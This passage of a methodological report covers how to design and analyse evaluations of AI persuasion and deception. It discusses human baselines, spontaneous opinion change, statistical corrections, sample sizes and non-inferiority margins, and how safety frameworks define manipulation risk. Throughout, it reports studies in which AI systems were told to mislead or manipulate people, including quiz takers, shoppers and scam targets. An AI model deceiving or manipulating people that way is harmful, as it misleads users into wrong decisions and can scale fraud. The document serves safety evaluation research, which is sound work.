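A neutral chat, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used, deals with part of this problem because both groups spend time in conversation. Any difference in opinions is then more likely to come from what the persuader said about the policy. But the comparison can't separate persuasive skill from information, because only one group heard any arguments. Five minutes of thinking about the policy might also change a person's mind without a persuader, and a chat about an unrelated topic would not show this effect.

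Cards come closer to separating skill from information, but the AI in a conversation can bring up facts that aren't on the cards. A stricter test would give the comparison group the AI's own arguments as plain text, so the remaining difference would come mostly from the back-and-forth of conversation. None of these groups shows whether a person could have been as persuasive as the AI, because testing that requires human persuaders.

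### Changes of mind without a persuader

Spontaneous changes of mind affect flip rates most when many people start near the middle of the scale. If a person's ratings vary randomly around the same opinion, a simple model gives the chance that the second rating falls on the other side of 50:

chance of crossing = Φ(−*d* ÷ *s*)

Here *d* is the distance between the first rating and 50, *s* is the standard deviation of the change between the two ratings, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With *s* at 10 points, someone who starts at 45 has a 31% chance of crossing 50, and someone who starts at 30 has a 2% chance. A persuasion evaluation on an unfamiliar topic could therefore record many flips that persuasion did not cause.

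Selecting participants by their first answer makes this worse. Flip rates count only people who began on the opposite side from the persuader, and some of them began there because their first rating was careless or unlucky. Their second ratings will tend to move back towards their usual opinion, and so towards the persuader's side. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Akbulut and colleagues had no group that simply answered twice, so the card group's flip rates combine persuasion by the cards with spontaneous change. If 10% of the health participants would have flipped without reading anything, the cards account for 36 points and the AI told to manipulate accounts for 45, which makes the AI about 1.2 times as persuasive. If 40% would have flipped anyway, the cards account for 6 points and the AI for 15, which makes it 2.4 times as persuasive. The AI's lead is 9 points in both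 cases, because subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes the spontaneous flips they have in common. Evaluators can therefore trust the difference between the AI and text more than the ratio.

Spontaneous change could also explain some of the harmful switches that people made after talking to Sabour and colleagues' neutral AI. The researchers see these switches as a sign that the AI still had some bias. But people in the neutral group first rated the best purchase an average of only 0.7 points above the option the manipulative AI would have promoted, so a small change of opinion could have reversed their ranking. For emotional problems, the gap was 1.1 points and harmful switches were less than half as common. This fits the idea that people switched when they had no strong preference, but such people would also be easier for a biased AI to sway.

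Researchers who use each person's own unaided answers as the baseline face the same difficulty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time unaided and 82.6% with AI. When they had been right unaided and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer only 64.6% of the time. The AI may not have misled them in all of the other 35% of cases. Any change to a right answer makes it worse, so changes they would have made without AI also look like harm from the AI.

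The same experiment puts a rough limit on how often physicians had such second thoughts. They abandoned right answers 8% of the time when the wrong advice had no supporting citation, compared with 65% when it had one. If second thoughts were equally common in both cases, they can't explain much more than 8 of the 65 points. But the questions in the two cases may have differed in difficulty, and uncited wrong advice may have made some physicians more confident in their own answers.

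If no group answers twice without advice, changes away from the AI's answer can give another rough estimate of how often people change their answers spontaneously. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, could count how often pathologists who started on the AI's side of the 25% cut-off crossed to the other side, since the AI's advice is unlikely to have caused those changes. This would probably underestimate spontaneous change, because people have less reason to reconsider an answer when an adviser agrees with it.

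## Which human persuaders should an AI be compared with?

How much more persuasive an AI looks than people depends on which people it is compared with. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems against five groups of human persuaders, from online survey workers to debating champions, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group, but their lead over the weakest group was about twice their lead over the strongest.

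### Five groups of human persuaders

In the first three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Each effect in the table is the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, minus the change after a neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
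|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected in a tournament | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid research and coaching, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

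The AI moved people by about 13 points, 2.7 times the effect of the random laypeople but 1.3 times that of the coached debaters. The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average across three experiments. The coached debaters were about 3 points behind that average.

These groups differ in several ways, so the table doesn't show how much each advantage contributes. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. They did 2.5 points better than random laypeople, but they had twice the hourly pay, more practice and a chance to win £1,000. Some of the difference could come from effort or experience rather than talent.

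The canvassers were about as persuasive as the selected laypeople, even though they had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned almost six times as much per hour. Canvassing is usually spoken, so some of their skill may not have carried over to typing.

Coaching improved the debaters' persuasiveness only slightly, if at all. Forty-three of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they made about 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second, about half of it because the AI was slightly less persuasive the second time.

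Group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. The highest of the 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI's. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, because each person had only a few conversations. Without that correction, three people scored significantly above the AI, but luck alone would have produced about 16 such scores if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

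All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better, and so might a friend or a family doctor. Some kinds of deception depend on existing trust. A fraudster who impersonates a relative exploits the victim's trust in that relative, so a debating champion whom the victim has never met is a poor comparison.

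### Speed and message length

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The AI therefore seems to have won by writing more and faster, not by being more persuasive per word. Both humans and AI were more persuasive in the conditions where they made more checkable claims. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

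The chat platform may also have made the human persuaders less persuasive. They couldn't paste in text or start typing while waiting for a reply, whereas a real campaign worker could have a file of prepared answers. In a spoken conversation, the AI would lose much of its speed advantage because listeners can't take in 294 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, and say that people could be more or less persuasive when speaking.

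Testing the AI at full speed is a better way to judge risk if that is how people will encounter it. Testing a slowed-down version helps explain the AI's lead over human persuaders, but a fraudster's only reason to slow it down would be to make it seem human.

### Changed opinions are not errors

These experiments measured attitudes to contested policies, which have no correct answer. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups. Overall, the AI outperformed human persuaders by about 16.5 points. The 48% can't be compared with the 44.9% error rate in Liu and colleagues' quiz, because someone who changes their mind about a policy after learning accurate facts has been persuaded but not misled.

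The data on accuracy are more relevant to whether people are misled. The number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between 13 conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

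This suggests that a persuader could succeed with false claims as well as true ones, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured errors but used lay persuaders, while Michael and colleagues used trained debaters but an AI that is now outdated. Any comparison between a current AI and skilled human deceivers on matters of fact is therefore still largely a guess.

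### Donations, and effects months later

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than those who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the neutral group.

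The AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI did better partly because it got more people to donate (6 percentage points more than the canvassers) and partly because it got donors to give more.

Donating to a children's charity isn't a mistake, so this experiment doesn't measure deception either. It does show that the AI's advantage over human persuaders can extend from changing opinions to getting donations, at least when the amounts are tiny.

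The AI's lead also depends on when researchers measure it. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The immediate effect is enough for a fraudster, whose victim pays at once, but a political campaign needs an effect that lasts until people vote.

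### Scammers and advertisements

It is often most useful to compare an AI with the people who do the same job now. In *romance-baiting*, for example, those people are scammers who build a relationship with a victim over weeks and then propose a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a seven-day experiment in which participants chatted with a human operator and an AI without knowing that one was an AI. When asked to do a task, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's.

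Those figures come from a setting closer to real fraud than a 14-minute policy chat, but the human baseline needs careful interpretation. In the scam industry, many operators are trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations at once. Another person might do better than these operators with only one chat to manage, or worse without their experience. Doing a task for a chat partner is also a much smaller step than sending them one's savings.

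In politics, the usual alternative to a chatbot may be an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI models with real campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative. An advertisement is a low bar for a single encounter because it can't answer objections. But campaigns can show it to millions of people who would never agree to a long chat, so an AI that is more persuasive per person could still change fewer votes.

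### How well researchers document human baselines

Readers can judge a human comparison only if they know who the people were and what resources they had. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, using a checklist they drew from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that the methods behind existing baselines were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between AI and people, which they consider a problem for the many claims that AI is "super-human".

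Their review concerns how well people perform an AI's task, such as persuading someone, and not how often people are wrong without AI.

*HumanVQA* (2026), a later audit, examined 101 reports on tests in which AI systems interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score, but only one stated how much time people had and only one stated their screen resolution. Such details can change the result. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limits on time and length were enough to erase the AI's four-point lead over the best human group.

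Some fields have started to standardise how this information is reported. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks researchers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference. Most of this would suit persuasion evaluations too, although participants' pay and practice matter more in persuasion than in a test of knowledge.

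### Is it enough for an AI to be no better than a human deceiver?

Suppose an evaluation finds that an AI misleads as many people as skilled human deceivers do. Whether this is reassuring depends on what you think a safety test should measure.

One view is that the comparison should measure *added risk* (often called marginal risk), the harm an AI causes beyond what would happen without it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that this is usually the better standard when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. Fraud and propaganda are also much older than chatbots, so blaming an AI for all the fraud it is used in would exaggerate its effect. Restricting an AI that adds no harm would also disadvantage its users without protecting anyone.

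*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk that AI adds. Researchers break a harmful scenario into steps, use historical rates and past cases to estimate each step without AI, and then estimate how AI would change it. The approach works less well for the loss of control over AI systems, because there is no pre-AI version of that danger to measure.

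The increase should be measured in absolute rather than relative terms. The 2024 paper on risk thresholds gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a 5% rise in successful fraud could harm many more people than a doubling of a rare form of deception.

The opposing view is that comparing single conversations misses most of the danger, because AI can hold so many of them. A simple formula includes the number of conversations:

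added victims = (AI conversations × AI's excess error) − (human conversations replaced × human deceivers' excess error)

Suppose a gang holds 50,000 conversations a year by hand, with an excess error of 8 percentage points relative to people alone, and so misleads a net 4,000 people. It then switches to an equally persuasive AI, whose excess error is also 8 points above people alone, but which is cheap enough to hold a million conversations a year. The AI misleads a net 80,000 people, 76,000 more than the gang did, even though a test of single conversations would find no difference between them. If the AI had only taken over the original 50,000 conversations, it would have added no victims.

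It is uncertain how much cheaper AI persuasion is than human persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with human persuaders. This may overstate AI's advantage, because the estimate assumes that the chatbot works as well in real life as in a survey and uses a deliberately low figure for how well human persuasion works.

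The same research found that reaching people was difficult. An advertisement on Meta's platforms reached 8,253 users but led to only 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, less than 1% of those reached. This makes large-scale persuasion harder than the price of running a chatbot suggests. Reaching people is less of an obstacle for an assistant they already consult every day.

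### The same mistake many times

Scale also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose a million people get advice from 1,000 human advisers, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of giving harmful advice on a given day. On average, 10,000 people a day get harmful advice, and the number is almost always between 2,000 and 20,000. If all million people instead consult one AI that has a 1% chance each day of giving everyone harmful advice, the average is still 10,000, but all million get harmful advice on about one day in a hundred and nobody does on the other days.

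Banks, hospitals and courts that can cope with 10,000 scattered mistakes may not cope with a million identical ones. Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of being misled, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. That rises to 20% if they all rely on the same AI and are always misled together.

These are extreme cases, because an AI often gives different users different answers, and human advisers also share mistakes. A shared error can also be easier to fix, since a developer can correct it for everyone at once if someone notices it. But an evaluation of separate conversations will give the same error rate whether the errors are scattered or happen together.

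A finding that an AI is no better at deceiving people than human deceivers are is reassuring only if the AI won't lead to many more attempts to deceive, or to the same error everywhere. Added risk is still the right quantity to estimate, but for society as a whole rather than for a single conversation.

### Comparing new AI with old AI

The baseline can also shift from people without AI to people using earlier models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most developers' safety frameworks compare new models with existing ones, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this practice "a slippery slope", especially for models that anyone can download. Suppose each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points to people's error rate. Each comparison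 shows a small increase, but with the fifth model people make 15 more errors per hundred decisions than they did without AI.

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes some sense, because blocking it may prevent little harm if a fraudster can already use an equally persuasive model. But every company can make that argument about its competitors. The 2024 paper on risk thresholds warns that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

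### What the safety frameworks compare AI with

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability levels at which the company's models could cause severe harm without added protections. The manipulation level, which the company describes as exploratory, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" when people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as "relative to a baseline without generative AI".

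That baseline is a world with human fraudsters, canvassers and advertisements but no chatbots. An AI that only matched human deceivers could still reach the level if its sheer numbers made severe harm more likely. Beating every debater would not be enough if the likely harm were small. The wording specifies neither a minimum change in beliefs nor a group of human persuaders, so an evaluator can't tell from a lead of 5 or 8 points alone whether an AI reaches the level.

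When the company decides whether to release a model that has reached the level, it may use a different baseline, the capabilities of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, the company treats the risk added by its own release as probably low. This comparison is only one of several considerations, but it is open to the slippery-slope objection.

Google DeepMind's tests also don't fully match its baseline of a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the research by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for its manipulation tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison group in that research read one-sided cards, but the baseline world also has people who argue back.

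The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that these developers must assess, and defines it as the risk that a model helps someone carry out the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This can be done through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the definition includes "significantly enhancing capabilities" for all three. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect".

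The definition doesn't name a baseline. "Enhancing" implies a comparison with what a manipulator could do without the model, but the definition leaves open whether that manipulator already has other AI tools. It also mentions large populations, and the Code lists user numbers and scalability among the sources of risk. Together, these bring the definition closer to a measure of total harm than to a comparison between one AI and one person.

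The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, set measurable risk tiers based mainly on what their models can do, and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. Because developers make these judgments themselves, two companies could choose different human comparisons and both follow the Code.

The Code's one explicit comparison is with another AI. A developer can skip some requirements, such as independent outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. These conditions make gradual drift less likely, but a developer could meet them without measuring how often people mislead each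 other.

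## How should an evaluation be designed and its result calculated?

To measure all four baselines in one experiment, an evaluator needs five groups of participants: one working alone, one with neutral or static material, one with an honest adviser, one with a human deceiver, and one with an AI that tries to mislead them. Two-choice questions with known answers suit this design because errors are easy to count. In a sabotage evaluation, participants would check pieces of work instead, and each flaw they missed would count as an error.

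### Setting up the experiment

The evaluator first writes more questions than the experiment needs and gives them to about 50 people, who answer alone and don't take part in the main experiment. The evaluator might then drop questions with an error rate above 60%, because they leave the AI little room to add errors, and those with an error rate below 5%, because they leave an honest adviser little or nothing to correct. Dropping more of the easy questions would be a mistake, because Claude seems to have misled Liu and colleagues' quiz takers most on questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly alone.

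The pretest only selects questions and can't replace the group that works alone. If 5 of 50 people get a question wrong, the true error rate could be from about 4% to 21%, so some questions will pass the pretest by luck. The people in the pretest may also differ from those in the main experiment.

A computer then assigns each participant at random to one of the five groups. Everyone answers the same five questions, in random order, with the same time limit and the same warning about possible bad advice. A fixed bonus for each right answer gives everyone the same incentive, unlike the limited number of bonuses in Liu and colleagues' quiz. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends giving every group the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for groups that don't use them.

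The honest adviser can be the same AI model as the deceptive AI, but with instructions to help. It should not see the answer key, so that it makes its ordinary mistakes. The human deceivers should get the same information as the deceptive AI and argue for the same wrong answers.

Asking each participant only five questions limits how much they learn about the persuader. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, compliance with the deceptive Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question. At that rate, it would be about 6 points lower on the fifth question than on the first. The evaluator can report results for the first question separately to show how people respond before they have dealt with the persuader. Mixing in honest advice would make the evaluation more like ordinary use, but it would leave fewer deceptive conversations to analyse.

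After the last question, everyone who had an adviser answers the same question about whether the adviser was trying to mislead them. The group with the honest adviser supplies the false-alarm rate, which the evaluator needs to calculate d′.

The evaluator should decide in advance which comparison matters most. If the AI had no effect and the evaluator ran four tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 19%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks researchers to explain how they dealt with this problem and which analyses they had planned.

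### How many people did the AI mislead?

Let *p*₀ be the error rate in a comparison group and *p*₁ the error rate with the deceptive AI. The excess error is *p*₁ − *p*₀, which in Liu and colleagues' quiz was 44.9% − 29.8%, or 15.1 percentage points, compared with people alone. That is a share of all decisions, but a persuader can only mislead people who would otherwise have been right. *Abbott's correction* takes this into account:

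share of would-be-right decisions turned wrong = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)

For the quiz, the result is 15.1 ÷ 70.2, or 21.5%.

The formula comes from research on insecticides. Some insects die during a test for other reasons, so counting every dead insect overstates the poison's effect. Abbott (1925) published the correction in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, and the test methods of IRAC, an industry committee on insecticide resistance, still use it. Economists also use the formula to measure persuasion. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, give the example of people who vote Republican after watching Fox News but would not have done so otherwise. The formula leaves out viewers who would have voted Republican anyway.

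A corrected rate needs its own confidence interval. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, warned that researchers were reusing the uncertainty of the uncorrected rate, which made their results look too reliable. In the quiz, the uncorrected rate of 44.9% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Applying that margin to the corrected rate of 21.5% would give a range of about 18% to 25%. The spread of scores in both groups implies a wider range, about 16% to 27%, because the error rate of people without AI is also uncertain.

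Abbott's correction also assumes that the persuader never moves anyone from a wrong answer to the right one. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for insecticides, which don't save insects that would otherwise have died. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) describes the assumption as plausible for persuasive messages too, because they push people in one direction. But a person who distrusts an AI may choose the opposite of whatever it recommends. If they were leaning towards a wrong answer and the AI argued for it, they could end up right as a result. Quiz takers complied less often overall after they had seen through one of Claude's wrong arguments (60.5%, compared with 72.6% before).

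Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show what an experiment can establish without this assumption. The share of all decisions that the AI turned from right to wrong must lie between two limits:

lower limit = *p*₁ − *p*₀, or 0 if that is negative

upper limit = *p*₁ or 1 − *p*₀, whichever is smaller

For the quiz, the limits are 15.1% and 44.9%. Every decision belongs to one of four types, and we can't tell from the experiment how many belong to each. The table shows three mixtures that would all produce error rates of 29.8% without the AI and 44.9% with it.

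| Share of all decisions | AI corrected nobody | AI corrected 5% | AI corrected as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with or without the AI | 55.1% | 50.1% | 25.3% |
| Right alone, wrong with the AI | 15.1% | 20.1% | 44.9% |
| Wrong alone, right with the AI | 0% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Wrong with or without the AI | 29.8% | 24.8% | 0% |

The last column is hard to believe, because an AI arguing for the wrong answer would have to correct every person who would have been wrong without it. The truth is probably much closer to the first two columns, but we can't prove that from the error rates alone.

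By the same reasoning, if an AI more than doubles the error rate, it must have caused more than half of the errors in the AI group, however many people it corrected. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a similar rule, holding a company responsible for an illness if exposure to its product more than doubled the risk, because exposure then probably caused any given case. In the quiz, the error rate rose by a factor of only 1.5, so Claude must have caused at least 34% of the errors in its group.

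An evaluator can narrow the limits by calculating them for each question and averaging the results. The gap between the limits is never wider than *p*₀, so if 5% of people get a question wrong without the AI, its limits are at most 5 percentage points apart. If 20% get that question wrong with the AI, the AI must have misled between 15% and 20% of people.

All these formulas measure the effect of assigning people to a persuader. If some people never read its messages, the effect on those who did may be larger. For example, only about 70% of participants in the Pakistani trial with planted errors consulted ChatGPT. Jun and Lee show that when some people miss a message, the corrected rate is only a lower limit on how persuasive the message is, even if it never has the opposite effect.

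### How many participants are enough?

An experiment's *power* is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the effect is real and of a given size. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, each group needs about this many people if each person answers one question:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 15%, the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 138 people per group. A rise from 45% to 55% is also 10 points, but detecting it takes about 389 people per group because error rates near 50% vary more by chance.

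Detecting a smaller effect takes far more people. A rise from 45% to 50% takes about 1,560 people per group to detect, four times as many as a rise from 45% to 55%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, to avoid setting bad precedents with false positives. At that threshold, detecting the two 10-point rises requires about 233 and 659 people per group. The stricter threshold makes sense for a company claiming that its AI helps people, but it is risky in a safety test, where missing a real danger can be worse than a false alarm. If the evaluator applied it without recruiting more people, the chance of detecting the rise from 45% to 55% would drop from 80% to about 50%.

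These calculations matter when a developer cites a persuasion evaluation in deciding whether to release a model. That is a yes-or-no decision, and transcripts don't show how often people would have been wrong without AI. Some researchers doubt that the calculations are worth making. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial run of an experiment on how much AI helps people with laboratory work. It concludes that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power, partly because regulators don't currently need a yes-or-no answer from them. In a persuasion evaluation, descriptions can show how a persuader succeeds, which an error rate can't.

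### When each person answers several questions

Five answers from one person give less information than one answer each from five people, because some people know more or are easier to mislead. The *design effect* is the factor by which the number of answers has to grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers per person, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike one person's answers are. *ρ* is 0 if those answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong.

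The spread of scores in Liu and colleagues' quiz gives a rough estimate of *ρ*. If answers had been independent, the standard deviation of scores would have been about 14 points for people alone and about 24 points for people with the deceptive Claude. The actual standard deviations were 18 and 31 points, which imply a *ρ* of about 0.06 for people alone and 0.2 for people with Claude. People seem to have differed more in how easily Claude misled them than in how well they did on their own.

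With a *ρ* of 0.2 and five answers per person, the design effect is 1.8. An evaluation that would need 389 people answering one question each therefore needs about 700 answers (389 × 1.8), or 140 people answering five each. Treating the answers as independent would suggest that 78 people were enough. Asking ten questions instead of five would only reduce the number of people from 140 to about 109, and would give each person more time to notice what the AI is doing.

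Answers to the same question are also alike, and so are answers from people who talked to the same human deceiver. If one gifted deceiver misleads 20 participants, the 20 errors are better evidence of that person's skill than of how well human deceivers do in general. A standard remedy is a statistical model with separate terms for participants, questions and deceivers. The model can't make up for having only a handful of questions or deceivers, however many participants there are.

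### Is the AI no worse than a human deceiver?

A developer may want to show that its AI misleads no more people than human deceivers do. A significance test that finds no difference doesn't show this, though concluding from it that the two are equal is a common mistake. Suppose 19 of 50 people make an error with a human deceiver and 23 of 50 do with the AI. The difference of 8 percentage points isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +27 points, so the AI could be slightly less deceptive than people or much more so. A developer could even get a non-significant result on purpose by testing very few people.

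Small safety studies are common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier experiments on whether AI helps people with biological tasks, including one with 8 participants that reported no evidence of an effect. A study that small could easily miss even a large effect.

Larger studies can have the same problem. In Liu and colleagues' follow-up, overall compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with human persuaders. The difference was not significant, and Liu and colleagues call it "near-parity". But its confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +6.7 points, so DeepSeek's true lead could be almost as large as Claude's 7.6-point lead over human persuaders in the first study.

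A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the developer. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Here, "worse" means misleading more people. The evaluator sets a margin, the largest difference that would still be acceptable, and the AI passes only if:

upper end of the 95% confidence interval for (*p*<sub>AI</sub> − *p*<sub>human</sub>) < margin

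A small or careless experiment has a wide confidence interval, so it makes the AI more likely to fail.

The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any AI can pass if the margin is wide enough. In Liu and colleagues' first study, the error rate was 7.3 points higher with the deceptive Claude than with human deceivers, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 12 points. Claude would fail with a margin of 10 points, but with a margin of 15 it would count as "no worse" than human deceivers, even though it was significantly worse.

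The human deceivers' effect is a useful guide for setting the margin. They raised the error rate by only 7.8 points over people alone, so with a margin of 10 points, an AI could pass even if it were more than twice as effective at deceiving people. The number of conversations also matters, because if an AI holds a million deceptive conversations in place of human ones, a margin of 5 points allows up to 50,000 additional victims.

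Narrower margins require more participants. If the true error rate is 38% with both the AI and human deceivers, a margin of 10 points requires about 370 people per group for 80% power, and a margin of 5 points requires about 1,480. These figures again assume one answer per person.

Even a precise test can give false reassurance if the human deceivers have strong credentials but little actual skill, or if the questions are too hard. If neither the human deceivers nor the AI mislead anyone, the AI passes easily. Comparing the results with those of the group that works alone guards against this by showing whether the human deceivers raised the error rate at all.

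### What the design costs

Asking people for an answer before the conversation shows who changed their mind, but people may stick to that answer or reconsider it simply because they are asked again. Akbulut and colleagues asked every group for a first opinion, including the group that read cards. This kept the comparison fair, but it can't show how people would have responded without being asked beforehand.

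One solution is to ask a random half of each group for a first answer. If the excess error is similar in both halves, asking probably did little harm. Another is to have everyone answer a few different questions alone before the experiment begins. The evaluator can then adjust for how well each person did, which makes the estimate more precise without committing anyone to an answer on the experiment's questions.

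Easy questions need fewer participants and leave less doubt about how many people the AI misled. But people mostly seek advice when they are unsure, so a test in which only 5% of people would answer wrongly without AI may have little to do with the decisions an AI could influence. An evaluation can include both easy and harder questions and report their results separately, though this requires more participants.

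Extra groups also cost money, and human deceivers cost the most. Liu and colleagues needed 354 human persuaders for 354 quiz takers, so persuaders made up more than a quarter of all participants. Skilled persuaders cost even more. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their 56 elite debaters an average of £159 each in bonuses for conversations, plus about £240 each for preparation. That comes to about £22,000, or roughly £21 per conversation, before any prize money.

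With five questions per person, a *ρ* of 0.2 and an unaided error rate of 30%, an evaluator needs about 130 people per group to detect a 10-point rise. The five groups would contain about 650 people, and pairing each participant in one group with a different human deceiver would add 130. Showing that the AI is no worse than those deceivers, with a margin of 5 points, would take about 530 people in each of the two groups. Every comparison uses the deceptive AI's group, so making that group twice as large as each of the others gives slightly more precise results for the same total number of participants.

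An evaluator who can't afford all five groups should keep the group that works alone and, if possible, the group with an honest AI. Neither group requires human persuaders.

### Reporting the baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, is a good template for describing baselines in persuasion evaluations. It has 28 criteria and awards full, partial or no credit for each. The details must appear in the developer's own report on the model, so a reader doesn't have to find them in another paper. The table adapts the most relevant criteria to persuasion.

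| What the standard asks for | What a persuasion evaluator could report |
|---|---|
| Number, qualifications and recruitment of human participants | The same for every comparison group and for the human deceivers |
| Human results with a measure of uncertainty | Errors, number of people and confidence interval for each group |
| Differences between the human and AI versions of the test | Differences in instructions, information, speed and message length |
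| Time, resources and motivation | Time limits and time spent, web access, pay and bonus rules |
| A reason for having no human baseline, and another comparison | Why there were no human deceivers, and which comparison group replaced them |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | The main comparison and the margin, with the date when the evaluator set them |

Developers have often left out such details. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three AI models from spring 2025. None of the three specified concretely which results would have changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts,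 the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

The standard covers only how well developers report a test, so a badly designed evaluation can still get full marks. It also excludes experiments on how AI changes what people do. A persuasion evaluator therefore has to add details the standard doesn't require, such as how many people dropped out of each group and how the analysis handled several answers from the same person.

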